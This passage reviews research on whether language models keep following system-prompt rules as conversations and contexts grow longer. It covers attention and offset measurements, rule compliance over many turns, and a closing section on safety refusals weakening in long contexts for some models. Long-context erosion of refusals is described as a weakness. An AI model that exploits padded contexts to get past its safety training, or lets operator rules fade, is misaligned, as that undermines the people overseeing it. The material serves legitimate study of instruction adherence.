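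Models can follow far fewer rules at once when the rules are more varied. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at a time, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest, obeyed every rule in at least half of its answers until it was given seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

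That looks close to Cowan's limit, but a model with no limited store could produce the same figure. If it obeys each rule 80 percent of the time, the chance of obeying them all falls below half at four rules. At 90 percent it takes seven rules, and at 99 percent it takes 69. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, which fits this explanation better than four slots, where one rule would have to push out another. The success rate on individual rules did fall, though, by about 8 percent of its previous value with each added rule.

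To make rules as uniform as possible, Kutomanov had each one instruct GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Every rule was equally simple, and its trigger was easy to see. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules at 95 percent accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Accuracy therefore depends on how much work the rules create as well as on how many there are. This loosely resembles Duncan's finding that extra requirements can make people neglect a rule they know.

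A second task can also interfere. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences, some of which were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread the implausible sentences more often when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. Four other models generally did about as badly whether or not they had to solve the sums, so for those models the presence of the sums was enough to interfere.

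### Storage, retrieval or action

Three of these results are close to four. GPT-3.5's figure of three letters probably reflects drift to an easier task, and the older models' figure of three pairs does not hold for newer models. Many models fall below half at three rules, but that figure depends on using one half as the passing mark. Cowan's estimates for people mostly fall between three and five, while the figures for models range from three to several hundred, depending on the model, the material and the passing mark.

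None of the experiments counted chunks in Cowan's sense. Wang and Sun came closest by lengthening each value with unrelated words, and every model's accuracy fell below 40 percent at ten words per value. This shows that longer items can reduce accuracy, but ten unrelated words are not a chunk. A fair test would use groups that the model already knows well, as Chen and Cowan did when they taught people pairs of words, and compare them with the same number of separate items.

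It is harder to say at which stage models fail. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why recall scores can't settle this:

$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $b$ is the probability of guessing correctly, $s$ is the probability that the model has kept the fact in usable form, and $a$ is the probability that it can retrieve a fact it has kept. With $b$ at 4 percent, a model scores 52 percent whether it keeps half of the facts and retrieves all of those or keeps every fact and retrieves half.

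Other evidence makes a small store unlikely in current models. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the same five models a text of about 64,000 tokens that described 1,097 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. The models answered at least 98 percent of questions about single facts correctly. A model that can look up any of a thousand entries has access to far more than four. It starts to have difficulty when it must pick the right entry from several similar ones, or when one answer has to satisfy many entries at once.

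Gong's classifier and erasure experiments indicate that much of the failure in the n-back test occurs after retrieval, when the model turns what it has found into a decision. The evidence about rules is less direct. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which a parallel task lowered compliance with formatting rules by 2 to 21 percent but hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90 to 100 percent. The models could evidently carry out the rule, so they had either failed to retrieve it or given it too little weight against the other task. Repeating a rule makes it both easier to find and more recent, so the recovery doesn't show which explanation is right.

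## How much of a prompt's trace remains inside the model

A system prompt can stay in the context word for word while its effect on the model's internal state shrinks. Early evidence came from conversations between chatbots. Later work compared a model's computations after two different prompts, with the rest of the context kept the same.

### Eight rounds between two chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to answer in French and the other to sound joyful. The researchers wrote 100 such prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Each came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the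 question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

To test a chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with the probe question and had the chatbot answer again. The conversation then continued without the probe, so the test couldn't remind the chatbot of its instruction.

In 200 conversations of eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10 percent. LLaMA2 also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

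To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked how much of the attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, went to the system prompt over 12 conversations. Their plot, which covers a single attention head, shows that this share stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote an answer, then dropped sharply between turns.

In the plot, the system prompt's share barely fell as the chatbot wrote its answer, then dropped when the partner spoke. If every token weighed the same, as uniform dilution assumes, the share would instead fall steadily during the answer. With a 100-token system prompt, a 50-token first message from the partner and a 200-token answer, it would go from 67 percent at the start of the answer to 29 percent at the end. The partner's next message would then lower the share no more than the same number of the chatbot's own tokens.

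Li and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer, they assume that the vectors of the prompt's tokens point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. They prove that the text the model writes stays close to that cone, whereas a user's message can widen the cone by adding new directions. The proof doesn't show how much attention the prompt loses.

If the explanation is right, incoming mail and tool results should weaken an agent's system prompt more than the agent's own writing does. The evidence is thin, because the plot shows only one attention head of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift in behaviour was measured in a 70-billion-parameter model and in GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues say only that the two findings occur together.

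### Comparing two prompts over the same text

An investigator who wants to know whether the email agent still carries its rule after an hour's work might run the agent with and without the rule and compare its internal states. But the two runs would soon produce different emails, and any difference in the internal states could come from those emails. Xiang avoids this by following both prompts with exactly the same text, written by people. The prompt offset is the difference that remains:

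$$\text{offset}_l(t) = h_l^{B}(t) - h_l^{A}(t)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two prompts, and $h_l^{A}(t)$ and $h_l^{B}(t)$ are the model's vectors after layer $l$ at the $t$-th token of the shared text when that text follows $A$ and $B$, respectively. Because the text is the same in both cases, only the prompts can cause a difference between the vectors. The length of the offset vector, $\delta_l(t)$, measures the size of that difference.

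An offset also has to stand out from the changes that the later text causes. Xiang therefore follows each pair of prompts with eight different passages and looks for the part of the offset that is the same after all of them. In nearly every model, the variation between passages stays about constant as the text gets longer, so how easily someone could use the vectors to tell the prompts apart depends on how fast the common part of the offset shrinks.

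The main experiments use 400 pairs of prompts, mostly single sentences of about 26 to 32 tokens. The two prompts in a pair differ by one word, paraphrase each other, are English and French versions of the same sentence, or are unrelated. Wikipedia passages follow the prompts.

### Direct and relayed influence

A prompt can affect a later token by two routes. On the direct path, the later token attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to a token in between whose vector already contains information from the prompt. The words after the prompt are the same in both runs, but their vectors can differ, and attention can pass these differences to later tokens.

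Xiang's proof follows both paths from layer to layer. At the $i$-th token after the prompt, the offset satisfies

$$\delta_l(i) \le u\,\delta_{l-1}(i) + v\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i) + w\,\frac{P}{i}$$

$P$ is the length of the prompt, or of the longer prompt if the two differ in length, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are constants that depend on the model. The first term is the token's offset one layer earlier. The second is the relay path, where $\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i)$ is the average offset, one layer earlier, of all the tokens since the prompt. The third is the direct path, which shrinks as the prompt becomes a smaller part of the context.

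The later tokens enter the first layer with identical vectors, so there is nothing to relay yet, and the offset after that layer is at most a constant times $P/i$. In the second layer, the relay path averages offsets of about $P$, $P/2$, $P/3$ and so on up to $P/i$. These add up to roughly $P\ln i$, so their average is about $P(\ln i)/i$. Each further layer can add one more factor of the logarithm. For a model with $L$ layers, the result after $t$ tokens is

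$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

which is of order $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$. The proof assumes that attention scores have a limit and that the vectors entering the normalisation steps don't get too close to zero. It covers most standard transformers but not the fixed-size layers in models such as Kimi K3, or softmax variants that raise the scores as the context grows.

The offset must approach zero as $t$ grows, because $t$ eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm. At realistic lengths, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. For a model with 12 layers and 2,000 tokens of later text, the fraction $(L+\ln t)^{L-1}/t$ is about 80 billion, before multiplying by the constant or the prompt's length. The bound becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. With a 25-token prompt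 and a gap of 17, typical of some early layers in the trained Pythia-160m, $Pe^{\Delta}$ is about 600 million tokens.

### The measured decay

How fast the offset shrinks at practical lengths is therefore a matter for measurement. Xiang finds that it falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means faster fading. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, which have the same design but random weights. Averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair, the values include these:

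| Model | First layer, trained | Last layer, trained | Last layer, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.55 | not measured |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text leaves $10^{-0.6}$, or about a quarter, of the offset. The same arithmetic gives the other figures here:

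| $\alpha$ | Offset left after 2 times as much text | After 10 times | After 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every token weighs the same, no relay) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.6 (typical trained model) | 66% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.35 (typical untrained Pythia) | 78% | 45% | 20% |

Under this law, the prompt loses the same proportion of its trace between 20 and 200 tokens as between 200 and 2,000, so most of the absolute loss comes early. These exponents describe the part of the offset that is the same whatever text follows. The whole offset shrinks a little more slowly, because some of it changes direction with the text. In the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the whole offset's exponent is 0.52 to 0.57, so 27 to 30 percent of it remains after a tenfold increase in text.

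The shape of the curve matters more than the exact exponent for the comparison with Cowan's theory. If the focus of attention is limited, the offset should drop early and then level off. In the Pythia models it keeps shrinking to the end of the measurements. This is closer to dilution, though the offset shrinks more slowly than it would if every token had equal weight.

The offset between two prompts shrinks at about the same rate whether they differ a little or a lot. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ is 0.69 for prompts that differ by one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences, though the unrelated sentences leave a larger offset. The offset between paraphrases shrinks somewhat more slowly, with an $\alpha$ of 0.59.

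Training makes a model lose its prompt faster, and the relay path accounts for much of the difference. In the 11th layer of the untrained Pythia-160m, 97 percent of the late offset (measured by its square) comes through relay, and that part hardly shrinks. The direct part shrinks with an exponent of 0.68. The relayed part starts to fade too between roughly 300 million and one billion tokens into training. In the fully trained model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel, so their separate exponents no longer indicate how fast the total shrinks.

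Fading doesn't have to be learned from human writing, because offsets also shrink in untrained models, whose weights are random. Xiang reproduces their curves with a simplified model in which every head spreads its attention evenly and each layer passes on a fixed proportion of the offset. This model closely matches the curves in all 15 measured layers when fitted to the untrained Pythia-1b. No similar model yet explains the exponents of trained networks.

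In trained models, how much of the prompt's trace remains depends on what the later text contains. Xiang replaced the Wikipedia passages with Wikipedia sentences in random order. The trace faded at the same rate as before in the untrained Pythia model, but the deeper layers of the trained models kept more of it. In the last measured layer of Pythia-1b, the exponent for unrelated prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives those layers more relevant material to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but hasn't tested this.

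That result fits both the focus account and dilution with unequal attention scores, so it doesn't distinguish between them. But it is evidence against any account in which only the number of tokens matters.

### How far the measurements reach

The largest model Xiang tested has 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest texts are about 2,000 tokens. An agent's context can be a hundred times longer. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.6 from 2,000 to 200,000 tokens, the offset would shrink to 6 percent of its size at 2,000 tokens, but nobody has measured whether $\alpha$ stays constant over that range.

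A simple extrapolation may not hold, because the decay slows near the end of the measurements in both trained Qwen models. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the decay exponent in Qwen2.5-0.5B drops to between 0.23 and 0.57, depending on the layer. In the first layer it is 0.24, and at that rate doubling the text would leave 85 percent of the offset. In the larger Qwen model, the decay stays fast in the first two layers but slows in most later ones.

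A slowdown could be the start of the plateau that a limited focus predicts. Xiang ruled out three other causes: a bias in the estimates, a sink that differed between the prompts, and headings or other long-range structure in the Wikipedia text. In the smaller model's first layer, the slowdown appears to come from an oscillation. Attention to the prompt falls as dilution predicts on average, but it swings about 30 percent above and below that prediction as the distance grows, possibly because of the rotary position encodings. The oscillation makes a plateau unlikely in that layer, but Xiang hasn't explained the slowdown in the larger model's deeper layers.

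The tested models had also been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Instruction training could matter, because when Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, the chat version gave more attention to the system prompt, although that attention still declined from round to round.

A more basic limit is that the Wikipedia passages never referred back to the prompt, so they gave the model no cue to use it. As in the prospective-memory experiments, a rule that leaves only a faint trace during unrelated work might still be followed once a request cues it.

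The offset also adds up every difference between two prompts, whether or not the difference affects the next action, so its size doesn't measure obedience. A small offset in the right direction could still stop the agent from sending an email, even though a larger one might change only its tone.

### Why attention weights mislead

Attention weights are much easier to collect than offsets, so researchers often use them to measure the prompt's influence. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) recorded the last layer's attention to the start of the prompt, averaged over its heads, in nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In one test they kept the question and the evidence the same and added neutral filler. The model gave the prompt substantial attention with 192 tokens of context, but with 1,446 tokens its attention to the prompt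 was near zero throughout the 60 steps they recorded.

Marwah and colleagues combine this attention score with two other signals in a "fatigue" index. The index predicts declining performance well, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Falling attention may therefore be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the prompt has lost its influence.

In the untrained Pythia-160m, almost all of the late offset in the deeper layers comes through relay, so counting attention to the prompt's own tokens would miss almost all of the prompt's influence. In trained models, this count can instead overstate the prompt's influence, because attention sinks in the prompt draw much of the weight but carry nothing specific to that prompt. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the offset's decay only during a short stretch early in training. Before then, this measure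 missed relay, and afterwards sinks dominated the weights. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors didn't solve the problem.

*HIPO* (2026), which trains models to give system prompts more authority, reports the share of attention on the system prompt but cautions that attention weights are not strict proof of cause. The same caution applies to the flat stretches and sudden drops that Li and colleagues saw in one head. Their plot shows only that head's attention weights, and other heads or the relay path may have carried the instruction.

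### Rescoring the same poem

Another way to avoid the problem is to look at the model's output. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt changes the probability of each word in a fixed text. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems on 1,089 topics, each an animal or a pair of animals. They then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and recorded the new probabilities. The new prompt either reworded the request or asked the model to rate a poem.

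With the first set of prompts, rewording the request changed the probability of a token by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and switching to a request for a rating changed it by 3.4 points. The effect of the switch was largest at the start of the poem. According to the fitted curve, it fell from about 4.1 points at the tenth token to 2.0 at the hundredth, when the model had ninety more tokens of the poem to predict from.

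This agrees with Xiang's result in much larger models. The drop to about half is slower than the drop to a quarter in the earlier example, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one describes probabilities and the other internal vectors. The studies also fit different curves. Marklová and colleagues use an exponential that can level off above zero, and 100 tokens are too few to show whether it does. For the original pair of prompts, the estimated floor could be anywhere from 0 to 1.7 points. For several other pairs, it was clearly above zero.

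The researchers repeated the test with four other models of similar size. In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect of switching tasks shrank but stayed larger than the effect of rewording. Both models are instruction-trained, which might help them retain a prompt, but Mistral-7B-Instruct is too, and it behaved more like the original Llama model.

### Influence that travels through the text

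If the offset becomes small enough, the next token depends almost entirely on the text so far, whatever the prompt was. The prompt can still have a lasting effect because it helped to produce that text. A model told to write in French writes its first sentence in French, and after a few paragraphs the text itself makes the model likely to continue in French.

Xiang tested this by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m generate text freely, with 32 runs for each prompt in three invented scenes. Xiang then used a simple classifier to try to identify the prompt from a stretch of the output, 32 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Pythia. After 512 tokens, the classifier identified the prompt's language 81 percent of the time for Qwen and 84 percent for Pythia, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed word, a paraphrase, or whether the prompt was written like a news report.

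But when the same text followed both prompts, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded almost as fast as that of a single changed word. The language therefore seems to last because the model continues the text already in its context. Even so, in each Qwen scene, between 4 and 11 of the 32 runs switched language, mostly to Chinese.

The test was small, and the proof bounds only the prompt's direct effect on each token, so many tiny effects could still add up over thousands of tokens. Even so, the result helps to explain why LLaMA2 began to follow its partner's instruction in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The partner's messages carried the effects of a system prompt that LLaMA2 had never seen.

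An accident with a deployed agent shows that conversation text can be a poor substitute for the system prompt. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the problem to the harness, which had sent the system prompt describing Paul only on the first turn. Later turns kept the conversation but used the harness's default system prompt.

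Fraile Navarro then recreated the fault. When the harness sent Paul's prompt on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong. When it sent the prompt only once and the agent then handled automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, and a single check was enough to cause the fault. But if the agent first had a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, it did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the prompt fixed the problem in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

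The conversation could therefore sustain the persona for a while if it contained enough of it, but normal replies didn't reliably show that the persona had survived. In another test without Paul's prompt, ten agents replied normally to a message that didn't mention Paul by name, yet all ten called themselves Claude when asked who was speaking. This test covered only one model and one harness, and it doesn't measure fading because the prompt was deleted. But it shows that a large, recent model was still getting something from its system prompt that the conversation didn't supply.

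The rule about outside addresses would leave even less trace in the text than Paul's persona did. An instruction to write in French shows in every sentence, but an agent that sends eighty emails to colleagues writes much the same emails with or without a ban on writing to outsiders. Until someone asks it to break the ban, the agent would have to rely on the original words in the system prompt, because almost nothing in its own output would reflect the rule.

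## Whether models keep obeying a rule that is still in the context

A rule that leaves only a faint trace inside a model may still determine what the model does when a request calls for it. Researchers test this directly by keeping the rule in the context, letting the conversation grow and counting how often the model obeys. Results vary widely. In one study, a rule lost most of its effect within 25 turns, while in another, two models kept a dozen facts and rules intact for at least 142 turns.

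### Eight rules over 25 turns

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Omission constraints are prohibitions, and commission constraints are requirements. Each trial was a scripted conversation in which the model helped engineers find out why a web application had lost a connection. The model had simulated tools for reading files, running commands and searching logs. On the second turn, the user told it to read a policy file containing eight rules and to acknowledge them. From the sixth turn on, the user only asked it to continue investigating.

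In each trial, the user asked for a detailed written summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules. Three rules required the summary to begin with "STATUS:", include the incident number and end with an audit tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 22 of 30 summaries (73 percent) at turn 5, but in only 6 of 30 (20 percent) at turn 25. It included each of the three required phrases in at least 93 percent of its summaries at every turn tested. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, broke none of the eight rules in 178 trials.

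These figures come from the plain version of the test. In a second version, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which lengthened the context by about 10,000 tokens. With these added, Mistral avoided bullet points in only 50 percent of summaries at turn 5, though by turn 25 the figure was 20 percent in both versions. Gemma broke a rule in 2 of 185 trials. The longest contexts reached about 35,000 tokens, far below the limits of current models.

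A third version, tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, used neutral tool descriptions of similar length. Gamage estimates that length alone explained 38 percent of the extra violations in Gemini and none in Llama, so the content of the added text seems to matter, at least in those two models.

### Whether prohibitions fade faster than requirements

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade as the context grows and requirements persist. Records for each separate rule cover only four of the 12 models, and they support a narrower conclusion. The table gives compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 in the plain version:

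| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with the audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
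| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Excluding Gemma, compliance was still at least 93 percent at turn 25 in ten of the table's 15 combinations of a model and a prohibition. The headline finding comes mainly from the rule against bullet points, with some support from Mistral's results on code blocks. Compliance with the requirements also varied. Qwen left out the audit tag in more than half of its summaries even at turn 5, while Nemotron followed all three requirements more often as the conversation went on.

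The bullet-point rule may be a special case. Lists suit a technical summary, as do code blocks for quoting logs, but a model has little reason to write one in the first person. Models may have obeyed some prohibitions because they had no reason to break them. This can't be the whole explanation, since headings also suit such a summary, and Mistral still avoided those 87 percent of the time. The bullet-point rule was also partly a requirement, because the policy file worded it as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points". The checking program counted even an indented bullet under a numbered item as a violation.

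Gamage describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but the model read them in a file that it opened with a tool, and the actual system prompt only described the job. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority than the contents of a file, so the same rules might have lasted longer if they had been in the system prompt. All eight were formatting rules, which Gamage chose because safety training doesn't reinforce them and a program can check them exactly. Whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade at the same rate remains untested.

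For the other eight models, the paper reports only how often a summary broke at least one rule. Across all 12 models in the plain version, the average rate rose from 38 percent at turn 5 to 52 percent at turn 25. The rate rose in seven models, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 47 percent and Claude 3 Haiku from 23 to 70 percent. Most figures come from about 30 trials, so small changes, such as GPT-4.1's fall from 10 to 3 percent, could be chance. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its rate could not rise even if the rules faded.

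Gamage states in the abstract that repeating the rules in time restores compliance, but none of the three versions of the experiment repeated them. Gamage used the measured decline to calculate how often to repeat the rules, at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, but didn't test these intervals.

### Separating more turns from more rules

Long conversations tend to accumulate rules, and a model given many rules at once follows each of them less reliably. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of the number of rules, using simulated conversations of 50 turns. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ten models with downloadable weights, which ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

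The researchers extracted the rules from real chats and discarded any that models tend to follow without being told. A typical rule was to avoid pronouns. A simulated user stated the rules in ordinary messages, then asked a new everyday question on each turn. A separate model judged whether each answer satisfied every rule in force. When tested on answers of known quality, this judge was right about 94 percent of the time.

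| Rules in force | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, given together at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, with two added later | 63% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% |

The number of rules stays constant in the first two rows, so the declines must come from the growing conversation. The 63 percent figure reflects both the growing conversation and the burden of extra rules, and accuracy dropped noticeably each time a rule was added.

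Once three rules were in force, models also did worse if the user had added them one at a time than if the user had given all three at the start. If distance from a rule were the only problem, the models should have done better with the newer rules, which were closer to the current question.

In another set of conversations, the user replaced the rule with a new one every 5 or 10 turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, and then fell faster than it had after the first rule. The models could therefore still follow a new rule after 40 turns of conversation, but they followed each rule less reliably in the turns after receiving it.

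Some of the drop in obedience to rules given at the start may be due to deletion. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest part of the conversation, which could have included the rule. Deletion can't explain the declines between rule replacements, because the current rule was never more than ten turns old.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. Its accuracy fell by at most 12 percent in the single-rule, replacement and random-mix tests, by 25 percent when three rules were given together, and by 40 percent when rules were added over time. Since most of the other models were small or mid-sized, the averages probably overstate the loss in the strongest models.

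### A rule in a coding agent's instruction file

Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows such instructions in 1,650 sessions, most of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule being tested was to start every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any use of it must have come from the rule.

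McMillan varied the file's length and the rule's position in it:

| Length of the file | Functions with the comment | Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% | Line 2 | 67.7% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% | Line 63 | 63.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% | Line 128 | 64.0% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% | Line 187 | 64.0% |
| | | Line 250 | 61.8% |

Neither length nor position had a detectable effect. The evidence is stronger for length, since the study could have missed a position effect of up to about 6 percentage points. Adding a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions made no difference either (64.1 percent with the contradiction, 63.7 percent without it). Even the 500-line file is short compared with the context of an agent that has worked for hours, so the result doesn't rule out dilution in longer contexts.

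Within a session, the odds that the agent added the required comment fell by about 5.6 percent on average with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that began with an 80 percent chance of adding the comment would have a 63 percent chance after 15 more functions.

The real decline was less regular. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, the comment appeared in 98 percent of the first three functions in its component files (files for separate parts of a page), 66 percent of functions 4 to 15, and 14 percent of functions 16 to 23. In files that defined whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high. When the agent added a login system, compliance in component files dropped from 90 to 55 percent, then rose to 84 percent.

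The agent often kept following the rule after first breaking it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still added the required comment to 55 percent of the functions after that. In the sessions where it explicitly mentioned the rule, about a tenth of the total, it complied 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in the rest.

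McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a fresh test. A decline in the same direction appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. The decline also counts against the idea that only prohibitions fade, because this rule is a requirement. Compliance fell even though each comment the agent wrote stayed in its context as an example to follow, as "STATUS:" did in Gamage's trials.

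### Tests that find little or no loss

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each conversation, the user set one rule at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. Later questions didn't mention the rule but encouraged the model to break it, for instance by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. An answer counted as a success only if it obeyed the rule and did what the user had just asked.

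The average success rate across the seven models was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64 to 54 percent, while the other six models averaged 95 percent at turn 3 and 96 percent at turn 12.

A further test ran those six models to turn 50 with rules about numbers, formats and logical conditions. They followed the rules in 68 of 72 answers at turn 12 (94.4 percent), 69 of 72 at turn 30 (95.8 percent) and 65 of 72 at turn 50 (90.3 percent), a difference small enough to be chance. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 were counting errors within the answer, made by models that could still state the rule. A smaller pilot with three models did find more failures between turns 20 and 50.

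Whenever a model failed in the main test, Zhu and Yuan asked it to state the rule in a copy of the conversation. The models stated it correctly after 70 of 79 failures. This fits the prediction that recall should outlast compliance, but it is weak evidence of fading because Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures and was already failing more than a third of the time at turn 3. Evidently, a model can break a rule it is able to state while the context is still short.

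Zhu and Yuan also tested restoring the rule just before the request, which Gamage had only proposed. This fully corrected about 62 percent of the failures. But the reminder has to be up to date. When the user had changed a rule and the reminder still contained the old version, models enforced the old one 74 percent of the time.

The paper also reports that exact rules about numbers and formats break more easily than remembered facts or personas. That claim is harder to assess because the scores by rule type contradict the overall scores. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averages 89 percent in the scores by rule type and 98.4 percent overall.

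The longest test with no loss is in Ma and Liu's (2025) *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a secret key. Every later message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. On each turn, the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items.

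GPT-4o kept all 12 through turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time. At 600 words a message, it had by then received about 85,000 words of distracting text. DeepSeek kept all 12 through turn 200. When the user tried to rename the project, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

This is good evidence that a long context doesn't necessarily erase early information, but weaker evidence that models keep obeying early rules. Most of the scoring checked whether the items still appeared correctly in the summaries. GPT-4o also often restated them word for word, which kept fresh copies near the end of the context. An email agent might retain its rule about outside addresses equally well if it repeated the rule in every reply, but agents don't normally do that.

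Another experiment in the same paper shows how far recall and compliance can differ. Ma and Liu sent GPT-4o a single message asking for a 1,000-word essay, with no long conversation beforehand, and it wrote 326 words.

### Trained refusals in long contexts

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This rule is stored in the model's weights, so it doesn't get further away or take up a smaller share of the text as the context grows. How well models follow it in long contexts is a useful comparison with how well they follow written rules.

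Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured this in a control condition with 15 models. They placed 100 openly harmful requests in contexts of different lengths and counted how often a model did not fulfil them. The average rate was 100 percent with no added text, 96 percent at 16,000 tokens and 95 percent at 64,000. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at 100 percent at the longest length. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 percent and accounts for more than half of the average decline. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97 percent.

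Agents were less predictable in *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), which gave four models harmful tasks that required several tool calls, followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent of tasks as the text grew. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the model neared the limit of its context window, then rose too.

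Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, refused about 80 percent of the tasks at first and far fewer at 200,000 tokens. The paper is inconsistent about the final rate, which is about 10 percent in the abstract but half the initial rate in the results section. At 200,000 tokens Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the lower refusal rate doesn't mean that it carried out more harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the added refusals in other models. Refusal rates alone are therefore a poor measure of safety in very long contexts.

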